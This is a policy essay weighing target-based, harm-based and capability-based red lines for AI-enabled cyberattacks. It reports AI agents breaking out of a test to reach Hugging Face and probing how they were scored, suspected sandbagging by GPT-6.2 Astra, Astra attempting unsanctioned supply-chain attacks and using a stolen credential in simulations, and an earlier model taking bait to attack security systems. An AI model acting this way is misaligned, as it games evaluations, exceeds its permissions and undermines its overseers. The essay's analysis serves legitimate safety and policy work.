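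An AI agent working inside a live network has much more information about its target. It can read machine names, see patient records and look up who owns an internet address. A developer could train it to stop as soon as it recognised a hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a digital emblem that would identify protected medical systems, much as a red cross identifies an ambulance. An agent could check for it automatically. Criminals could also use the emblem to find hospitals, which tend to be under pressure to pay ransoms quickly, so hospitals would have to weigh that risk before adopting it.

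A rule based on the target is therefore more practical for autonomous attacks than for help with code. This somewhat helps the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, since its infrastructure clause concerns agents.

### Interface's seven red flags

Instead of relying on a list of sectors, Interface tries to define when a state's peacetime hacking becomes irresponsible. Its author drew on a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers and conducted 34 interviews. The paper sets out seven "red flags", all of equal weight:

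1. causing physical harm, injury or death
2. inflicting widespread psychological harm
3. intervening in domestic political processes
4. triggering physical disruption or destruction
5. pre-positioning for civilian disruption
6. preparing the military battleground
7. lacking or losing operational control

Operators should avoid raising the flags, and a victim should treat them as grounds for a firm response. The flags cover many cases that a narrow reading of the UN norm misses, including Volt Typhoon and small hospitals.

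The paper describes its flags as guardrails rather than a definitive checklist, and they are not bright lines. The first depends on what happens to people, so the same outage could matter little in Rome on a mild autumn afternoon but kill people in Kyiv in winter. The second requires an analyst to judge whether an operation was visible enough to frighten the public, or whether its planners wanted to cause fear. Only some of the flags depend mainly on the target. An AI developer could not apply most of them to a request for code, because the answers depend on when, where and how somebody later uses the code.

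The seventh flag is perhaps the most useful for AI. It covers worms that spread without a reliable way to stop them, unsupervised contractors, and AI-generated attack code that operators did not review. A government could require its own hackers to avoid these practices without giving up any class of target.

In *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, a reply on the national security website Lawfare, Uren (2025) calls the paper a commendable effort but doubts that it will change much. He argues that the people who design cyber operations don't care about norms, so a German think tank's preferred rules won't influence them. Governments do care about political consequences and retaliation, so he expects a flag to matter only where a victim can credibly threaten the attacker with either.

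He finds the flags very uneven by this standard. States already observe the first flag, and the paper lists no state operation publicly known to have crossed it. The seventh could gain support because governments don't want an excited contractor to start a crisis. He thinks states mostly observe the flags on pre-positioning and preparing for battle, but ignore them when they can get away with it. Washington strongly objects to Volt Typhoon, for example, but has to weigh its complaints against disputes over tariffs, minerals and AI technology. On physical destruction, he notes that stronger states tend to attack weaker ones and may argue that a cyberattack spared the victim a bombing.

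Uren and Interface disagree less than his tone suggests. The paper concedes that operators rarely try to comply fully with norms and that they carefully weigh the political consequences and retaliation they might face. Its author hopes that clearer thresholds will help victims respond more consistently, and so make those consequences greater. Uren accepts that the framework could help with this.

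His objection also applies less to a commercial AI developer than to a military planner. A company that sells its model in Europe has to obey European law even if no foreign army threatens it. Regulators could therefore enforce a target rule against companies even if states ignored it in their own operations. However, companies could apply the rule only when they knew the target.

### Who decides to attack

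A September 2026 proposal from American and Chinese experts also mentions critical infrastructure, and readers could easily mistake it for a ban on attacking such infrastructure. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University make the proposal in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, which helps inform official talks.

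According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks by the United States or China on the other's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. This rule would restrict who can decide to attack, but it wouldn't put any target off limits. The United States would break the rule if an AI agent blacked out Shanghai on its own initiative, but not if an American officer ordered the agent to do it.

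The rule should reduce the risk that one government mistakes a malfunctioning agent's actions for an attack the other ordered, but it would not protect the people of Shanghai from a deliberate attack.

Jiang's proposals overlap with Sisson's but may go further. He would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. If those protections also bound human commanders, they would amount to a limit on targets.

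Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier text from the same dialogue, includes a clearer limit on targets. In it, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests that the two countries pledge never to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. An officer's approval would not excuse a breach. The pledge would not stop human hackers from attacking the same systems without AI, but it would make a ban on AI help much closer in form to the weapons conventions.

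Even the human-control rule needs a definition. Jiang wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they don't use the same words for different amounts of autonomy. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang says this will take more research on how armies use AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, another contributor to Sisson's earlier text, warns that the human role in many systems amounts to formal approval with little chance to intervene. An officer given thirty seconds to approve an AI-written plan for attacking two hundred substations would satisfy a rule that required only a human decision.

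Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agree AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. That principle covers the systems a state uses to control its own weapons, so a state could honour it while using AI to attack another state's systems. He also conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now.

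### A shorter list

If long lists cover too much, negotiators could start with nuclear command systems, hospitals and drinking water, which few people would defend attacking. The UN norms already include one very narrow rule, that states should not harm the systems of each other's authorised cyber emergency response teams. Interface counts this among the norms that operators can most easily apply. Each government can name its team, and an attacker doesn't have to estimate how many people depend on it.

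The legal case for a ban is strongest for hospitals. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid attacks on civilian hospitals in war, although a hospital can lose its protection if a party uses it to harm the enemy. A ban on AI help with attacks on hospitals could therefore build on an existing prohibition, which a ban covering cyberattacks in general could not. UN members also singled out medical facilities for protection in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. A ban on all access to hospital systems would meet some resistance from spies, who may want a foreign leader's medical records, but governments would give up very little by banning only the disruption of care.

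The ban could probably cover gaining access to drinking water systems as well as damaging them, because intelligence services would lose very little. Compliance would still be hard to verify, but a utility that found an intruder could report a violation of the ban without having to prove what the intruder had planned.

Almost no outsiders legitimately test nuclear command systems, so a developer could refuse requests about them without hindering defenders much. These systems are harder to identify than hospitals because governments keep many details secret. Sun points out that some satellite channels carry both nuclear and conventional messages. A hacker trying to disrupt an enemy's conventional forces might therefore interfere with nuclear command without knowing it. Jiang also wants researchers to study how flaws in private companies' systems could spread to nuclear facilities, which would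 remain exposed if a list covered only military systems.

A ban covering these three targets would come reasonably close to a bright line for states and for autonomous agents. A government that deliberately switched off a hospital could not defend itself by arguing about sectors or benefits. The ban would do much less to restrain models that write code for people, because the Windows flaw and the water controller look the same wherever they are.

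It would also leave out most of the attacks that worry governments, including those on power, banks, telephones and the fuel pipeline that prompted Biden's list. Some of these would harm the protected targets indirectly. In June 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals were not attacked themselves, but they postponed thousands of appointments and procedures, and one hospital trust later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Similarly, an attacker who cut a city's electricity could stop its water pumps without touching the water company's computers.

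Negotiators could add suppliers to the list, and then the power companies that the suppliers depend on, until the list was nearly as long as Biden's. Or they could forbid any attack that foreseeably shuts down a hospital or a water supply, whatever system the attacker enters. That would cover the Synnovis attack, but they would then have to decide how much disruption counts and how clearly the attacker must have foreseen it.

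## Drawing the line by the size of the harm

Negotiators who can't agree on a list of protected targets could instead forbid any attack that does more than a certain amount of damage. They could set this harm threshold in deaths, financial losses, people affected or hours of outage. It would apply to both a blackout and a ruined car factory, regardless of which sectors a government had listed. "More than $1 billion" also seems a much clearer limit than "critical infrastructure".

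Governments, insurers and AI companies have already set harm thresholds, mostly to decide which incidents require reporting or preparation. These thresholds differ so much that the financial loss OpenAI counts as severe is at least 14,000 times the loss that puts an incident in China's highest tier.

### China's four tiers

Since 1 November 2025, companies and agencies that run networks in China have had to sort cyber incidents into four tiers and report those in the upper three. Huld, in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, lists the indicators for each tier, including these:

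| Indicator | Particularly major | Major | Relatively large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure entirely down | Over 6 hours | Over 1 hour | Over 10 minutes |
| People who lose water, power or other daily services | Over 10 million | Over 1 million | Over 100,000 |
| People whose personal data leak | Over 100 million | Over 10 million | Over 1 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) | Over 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) | Over 5 million yuan ($0.7 million) |

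An incident has to pass only one of these thresholds, and it goes into the highest tier it reaches, according to PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives 10 million people for both the first and second tiers, but the second figure is almost certainly a slip, since PwC and Huld both give 1 million. A Chinese-language table of the 2023 draft by the consultancy Protiviti (2024) has the same thresholds of 10 million, 1 million and 100,000.

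The rules put speed ahead of accuracy. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report, and most other companies have four. After an hour, a power company knows that its systems have been down for more than ten minutes, but it can't know what the outage will cost. The reporting form, reproduced in the Japanese trade body JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), therefore requires only a preliminary tier. The rules, translated in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, also let operators send the basic facts first and add the causes and impact later. A wrong first guess does little damage when the tier only decides which officials to alert, but it would matter much more if the tier decided whether somebody had broken a treaty.

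The Chinese grading also counts things that other governments wouldn't call a cyberattack, or even a harm. It includes software faults and natural disasters. An incident also reaches the top tier if attackers put "illegal and harmful information" on a provincial government's home page for more than six hours, or if the material gets more than a million views. A political slogan on a hacked website could therefore rank as high as a power cut affecting ten million people. Negotiators could probably bargain over the financial threshold, but counting slogans would revive the dispute about information that has divided Russia and China from the West at the UN since 1998.

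### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to plan for "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The financial threshold is about 70 times that of China's top tier.

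The definition sets the same threshold of harm for weapons and cyberattacks but requires a different role for the model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing them. It covers a cyberattack only if the model itself carries out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

This leaves the same gap as the Beijing statement. If a gang directed a model throughout an attack on a hospital group, the cyber clause would not cover it, even if 60 patients died. The legislators listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the possible catastrophic risks in their findings, but they left help for human hackers out of the clause and didn't define "meaningful".

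The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A lawful American military operation that used a model to cause $2 billion of damage abroad would not count. A treaty would probably need a similar exemption for government hackers, though California's legislature had little choice about including one.

The figures changed during drafting. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes what appears to be an earlier version of the bill, with a threshold of more than 100 people. New York also lowered the death threshold in its RAISE Act. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* put the New York threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, compared with 50 deaths in California. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's figures, according to *New York Finalizes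 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two definitions of catastrophic risk as the same, but they seem to differ slightly. According to Wiley's summary, New York counts a model's escape from control only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and that part of California's definition has no such condition. The cyber clause has the same gap in both states.

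It is hard to think of a fact about cyberattacks that would justify setting the threshold at 50 people injured rather than 100. That isn't a serious objection by itself, since a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also arbitrary, and drivers can obey it because they have a speedometer. But an AI developer has no comparable way to tell how many people an answer will injure.

### OpenAI's higher figure

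OpenAI set its threshold far higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses this definition to choose which abilities to track, then sets separate levels for what a model can do.

The figures differ partly because they serve different purposes. China wants officials to hear about trouble early, so a low figure makes sense. California wants developers to plan for disasters and report them. OpenAI wants to identify the few dangers that might justify holding back a model. The figures don't imply that OpenAI thinks a loss of $1 billion is unimportant, or that Beijing thinks a loss of $14 million is a catastrophe. But a treaty banning attacks above a certain size would need the figure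 at which an attack becomes intolerable, and none of the three drafters was looking for that.

A single worldwide figure would also protect rich countries better than poor ones. Kiribati's annual output is roughly $300 million, so an attacker could destroy three years of it without reaching California's $1 billion. The Chinese grading partly deals with this by counting shares as well as totals, so an incident is particularly major if it affects more than half the people in a province, however few they are. A treaty could do the same with national populations or incomes. But the same malicious program might then cross the line in Kiribati but not in Germany, and its author might not know which country it would reach.

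### Two attempts to define systemic harm

Insurers have thought about this problem longer than most AI developers, because a single attack can bring them claims from thousands of customers at once. They call such an event systemic, and two British bodies have tried to define how large an attack must be to count as one.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grew out of the British insurance industry, began grading incidents in February 2025 on a scale from 1 to 5, based on the total loss to the UK and the number of organisations affected. It considers only events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organisations. A committee of experts chaired by Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, estimates the losses and assigns the category.

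The committee's first case showed that even counting incidents takes judgement. In spring 2025 hackers disrupted two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. The committee treated the attacks as one event because the same group claimed both, they happened close together and the methods were similar. It estimated the combined loss at £270 million to £440 million and put the event in Category 2. Applying California's phrase "single incident" would take the same kind of judgement. If a gang used one model to rob 1,000 firms of $2 million each, the harm would total $2 billion, but each theft might count as a separate incident, far below $1 billion.

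Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell policies, draws the line by an attack's effect on a state rather than by a figure. In August 2022 it told its members that standalone cyber policies beginning or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Model wording from the Lloyd's Market Association ties the exclusion to a "major detrimental impact" on the state through the disruption of essential services, such as hospitals, utilities and banks.

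Judging harm by how badly a state is functioning comes closer than a sum of money to what most people mean by a national disaster, and it works for small countries as well as large ones. But the insurance exclusion also depends on who sent the attackers, and both are hard to judge. In 2022 a criminal gang called Conti crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Whatever the damage, the exclusion would not have applied unless somebody could show that another state backed the gang. Lloyd's also told insurers to write down how the parties would settle who was responsible, because governments may take months to accuse anyone or never do so.

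The exclusion determines who pays for the damage from an attack, not whether the attack is lawful, and a dispute over it can go to court after the attack.

### Three incidents and five definitions

In 2020 the United States charged Russian officers over a program called NotPetya. The attack began on 27 June 2017 with a tampered update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many businesses in Ukraine used. NotPetya then spread by itself to companies around the world and made their data unrecoverable. In 2018 Andy Greenberg of Wired reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to him.

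At the end of August 2025, hackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The company shut down its systems to contain the intrusion, and its British factories stopped making cars for about five weeks. In October the Cyber Monitoring Centre classed the attack as Category 3. It estimated the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers.

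The third incident caused far less visible damage. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. There appears to be no public estimate of what the breach cost.

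The table applies each definition's measure of harm to these incidents. To allow comparison, it treats each incident as having happened in the country concerned and, for the American laws and OpenAI, as having been caused by an unsupervised AI model.

| Definition | NotPetya (over $10 billion) | Jaguar Land Rover (about $2.5 billion) | Hugging Face (no public figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's top tier | Crossed | Crossed | Undecidable |
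| California and New York | Crossed | Undecidable | Not crossed |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre, any category | Crossed | Crossed | Undecidable |
| Lloyd's exclusion | Undecidable | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The Jaguar Land Rover attack might not cross California's line, even though the loss was more than twice $1 billion. The law counts damage to property or loss of it, and much of this loss came from cars that were never built. A court might or might not decide that lost production is lost property. According to the California State Assembly, the earlier version of the bill counted damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered lost income more clearly. NotPetya is more likely to cross the line because it destroyed data, which the law can treat as intangible property, and only a tenth of the $10 billion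 loss has to qualify.

NotPetya is hard to classify under the Lloyd's test because of the damage it did in Ukraine. Greenberg reported that the worm hit hospitals, banks, power companies and airports there, and a Ukrainian minister estimated that it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. That may be a significant impairment of the state, but the government kept working, and reasonable lawyers could disagree. For a Danish or American company with damaged computers, coverage would also depend on whether its policy excluded losses outside the impaired state.

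The NotPetya claims under older policies show how long this can take. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023. The last insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

A treaty that used OpenAI's figure would have forbidden none of the three incidents. Even NotPetya, often described as the costliest cyberattack in history, would have had to do about 20 times as much damage to reach that figure. A treaty that used China's figure of $14 million would cover many ordinary ransomware attacks, because a loss of that size is not unusual for a large company.

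The Hugging Face breach fits the American laws worst, although it is the only case in which AI agents carried out the attack. The agents' conduct is close to what California's cyber clause describes, but nothing suggests that anyone was hurt or that the loss approached $1 billion. California requires a developer to report an incident if a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, if a loss of control has injured or killed someone, or if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Based on what METR described, only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. That rule excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test was one of those.

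Still, the definition concerns risk, so a regulator could reasonably treat the breach as evidence that something worse might happen next time. But the regulator would then be judging what the agents were able to do instead of the size of the harm.

### What a developer would have to know

A loss figure usually arrives long after the decision to help an attacker. Greenberg published the $10 billion estimate fourteen months after NotPetya. The Cyber Monitoring Centre took only about seven weeks to estimate the loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack, but it had to model the result and assume how quickly production would recover. Deaths can take longer to count. A hospital trust linked a patient's death to the attack on Synnovis, London's blood-testing service, about a year after it happened.

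Shared software makes the total damage hard to predict, even for the attacker. NotPetya entered through one Ukrainian tax program, yet it reached shipping terminals, a chocolate factory in Tasmania and Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. If the attackers worked for Russia, they presumably hadn't planned to hit Rosneft. The $10 billion figure is also a worldwide total, so a government can't use it to work out how much its own country lost.

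The harm from an attack depends as much on the victim's defences as on the attacker's skill. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had issued a fix for one of the main flaws the worm used. The worm could also spread with stolen passwords, so the fix alone would not have stopped it, but organisations with better-protected networks lost less. The harm also depends on luck. According to Greenberg, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network from a single surviving server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the worm arrived. Without that power cut, the same code would have cost Maersk more.

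Suppose a programmer asks a model for code that copies itself from one Windows computer to another. The code does no damage in a sealed laboratory. It might cost a company $50,000 if released into a well-maintained network, or $10 billion if spread through a popular tax program. The request is the same in all three cases. An AI developer required to refuse help only with attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage would have to predict how the programmer would release the code, who had installed which security patches, and whether a chance event such as a power cut would affect the damage.

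If a ban applied only to attacks that caused a certain amount of harm, an attack that failed by luck would go unpunished, however dangerous the attempt. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because it forbids making chemical weapons, or helping to make them, even if no one has been hurt.

A threshold is much more useful after the damage is done. A treaty could oblige governments to help investigate any attack that cost more than $1 billion, and to hand over or prosecute the people responsible. It could also let the victim impose sanctions or claim compensation. Investigators could wait for the final figures, and a dispute over whether the damage was $2 billion or $3 billion wouldn't affect the result, because both are above the threshold. Such a rule would have come too late to stop the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, but it would have mattered a good deal to the company's suppliers.

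### The argument from foreseeable harm

Supporters of a harm threshold can reply that the law expects people to avoid harm they could reasonably foresee, and rarely requires them to predict it exactly. A company that builds a weak dam is at fault even if it didn't know when the rain would come. SB 53 uses this idea when it refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk. On this view, a developer can be at fault if it knows that a model which writes such code for millions of strangers is likely to contribute to a disaster, even if it doesn't know what one programmer will do with one piece of code.

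This is a good reply, and it answers part of the objection. Expected penalties affect what a company does beforehand, so a rule about the size of harm can influence a developer before anyone suffers it. But the usual legal test for such duties works by weighing costs against benefits, which is what a bright line is supposed to avoid. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person is negligent if

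B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

In a simplified example, a safeguard would cost honest users $600,000 a year in delayed work and would certainly prevent an attack that would cost $1 billion. If the model without the safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to such an attack, the expected annual loss is $1 million, and the developer should adopt the safeguard. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000, and the developer may leave it out. The developer's duty therefore depends on a probability, and two competent experts' estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of ten.

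The experts have no agreed way to settle the difference. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, found that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act call for assessments of large-scale risks but largely leave the method undefined. The methods engineers use for nuclear plants rely on people being able to list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This works for a reactor with known parts, but a general AI model can fail, or help a criminal, in ways that nobody listed.

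Cybersecurity has a method called FAIR, which estimates how often attackers will try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack would cost. Jackson and colleagues point out that such frameworks assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. They see more promise in Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the stages of an attack and give the probability of each stage depending on the ones before. Such a diagram would at least show where two experts disagreed. For example, one expert might think that an AI model makes break-ins much easier, while the other thinks that most intruders would still fail to spread through the target's computers. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues say that it is difficult to get reliable ones from experts.

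Legislators sometimes weigh the foreseeable harm once and set a fixed limit for everyone, so that nobody has to estimate the harm again in each case. Drink-driving laws work this way. Most people who drive slightly over the limit get home without hurting anyone, but lawmakers decided that the risk was too high and chose an alcohol level that police can measure at the roadside. A driver over that level breaks the law even on an empty road.

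For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a breath test is a test of what it can do. SB 53 already requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they define and assess thresholds for whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law specifies how large a catastrophe must be, but each company decides which test results mean that a model could cause one.

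## Drawing the line at what a model can do: OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had defined in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to develop without special precautions. On 1 September 2026 it announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had those abilities in hacking, and it released the model two days later. Astra is therefore the best available case for judging a capability threshold, a limit based on what a model can do in tests, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

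### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous cyber ability. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find zero-days in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, whatever their severity, with no human help. Or it can invent a new way to attack hardened targets and carry out the whole attack, given only a general goal.

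OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At Critical, the duties begin during development, partly because a model that can break into hardened systems might also break out of OpenAI's own. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security such a model needs. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes this rule to show that companies have started putting red lines into practice, but adds that governments would need stronger definitions that are the same for every company.

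The framework has a similar halting rule for biological and chemical weapons. In that category, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The cyber definition of High doesn't mention novices and focuses on automation, much as the Beijing statement does.

### From August to September 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High level in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

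OpenAI already had another reason to be careful, because other models of its own had broken into Hugging Face in July. After that breach, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra tasks were also waiting for more secure computers.

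OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model under the new controls took about a fifth as much computing power as running it. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and declared in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold. The version it released on 3 September would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but would not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

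### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

The argument that OpenAI broke its rule starts from 7 August, when the company already thought Astra might be Critical. Its framework calls for "extreme caution" even with models that are only forecast to reach that level, yet OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while it was still working out the new security requirements. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but there appears to be no public version later than April 2025.

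OpenAI can reply that the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified the necessary protections. It specified stricter controls, stopped the work that didn't meet them, and did not find that Astra was Critical until September. By then, it had concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI also uses classifiers to catch such requests.

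OpenAI's reply is plausible, but it shows that the rule was never a red line in the campaign's sense, because the rule lets development resume once the company has specified adequate protections. OpenAI seems to have met that condition.

The condition is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the ailabwatch blog, objected that the phrase about sufficiently minimising risk, which OpenAI also uses for High, "doesn't really say anything", because the same words would be an adequate standard for a model of any ability. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee. A government could keep the condition and let an independent regulator decide, but that would be a licensing system, not a flat ban.

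The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. OpenAI's explanation for releasing Astra doesn't rely on this clause. But if a treaty had a similar clause, one reckless developer could weaken the rule for everyone else.

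The threshold affected OpenAI's decisions, since the company delayed parts of an important product and withheld some of its functions. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to the threshold, because the two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage, and it thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. In August it had promised to "evolve" the framework itself, and in November it was still using the High and Critical levels.

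That month it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no higher cyber level left to test for. A Critical rating was once supposed to stop development until OpenAI had worked out protections, but two models on the market now have one. The framework therefore defines no further point at which the company should stop, however much better at hacking the next model is.

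### One model and several scores

OpenAI's published evidence for the Critical rating begins with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI made a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than Sol on this set, and also found and used two zero-days while solving it.

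Human experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra wrote a file containing an exploit that, when the browser opened the file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's public account describes only a browser and an operating system. The framework lets the company make a "holistic judgment" from everything it knows, so the unpublished evidence may well justify the rating. But an outsider could not repeat that judgment the way a second police officer can repeat a breath test.

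Astra scored lower on other tests. Android Central reports a score of 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, another set of exploit-writing tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes asking the model to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded in 63 per cent of the easy tasks and 30 per cent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for Sol. A treaty that banned models scoring above 50 per cent would ban Astra if it used ExploitBench but not if it used ExploitGym.

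OpenAI also treats each test score as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better instructions or tools for it. To get closer to the model's full ability, the company tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it the best available software.

Even this fails if a model deliberately does worse when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this because outside biology evaluators got conflicting results and the model showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing it was being tested. The conflicting results could have other causes, but a regulator would have to rule out sandbagging before trusting a low score, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

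### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The Critical level measures what Astra can do, but people who fear losing control of AI also want to know what it does without instructions. UK AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other programs rely on, so the malicious code spreads to those programs' users.

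The targets were simulated open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so no real project was at risk. The finding could mean that Astra was more willing than earlier models to attempt attacks, that it was skilled enough to get further with attacks they couldn't finish, or both. A regulator would need separate counts of attempted and completed attacks to tell which.

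The finding doesn't show how much Astra helps a criminal who asks for an attack. It may also poorly reflect how the released product behaves, because evaluators sometimes remove safeguards that customers can't. In an earlier test that included Sol, UK AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. Such tests are still useful, since someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

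OpenAI's own tests seem to suggest the opposite. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach and added bait that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol took the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

Both results can be right, because a model may respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. Socket, a security company, makes this point about a further simulation, in which Astra caused 34 serious alerts in 54,218 tasks and Sol caused 73. Astra nevertheless searched for login credentials more often than Sol, and in one case it extracted a credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A treaty that relied on a single test of good behaviour could therefore approve a model that misbehaves in settings the test didn't cover.

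### Novices, experts and models acting alone

Other developers define dangerous cyber ability differently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that companies had published by January. The table compares five of them. Anthropic has since replaced the policy version listed here, and other companies may have changed their wording too.

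| Developer | What the model would have to do | Who does the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened systems, or carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | The model alone |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | A person or the model |
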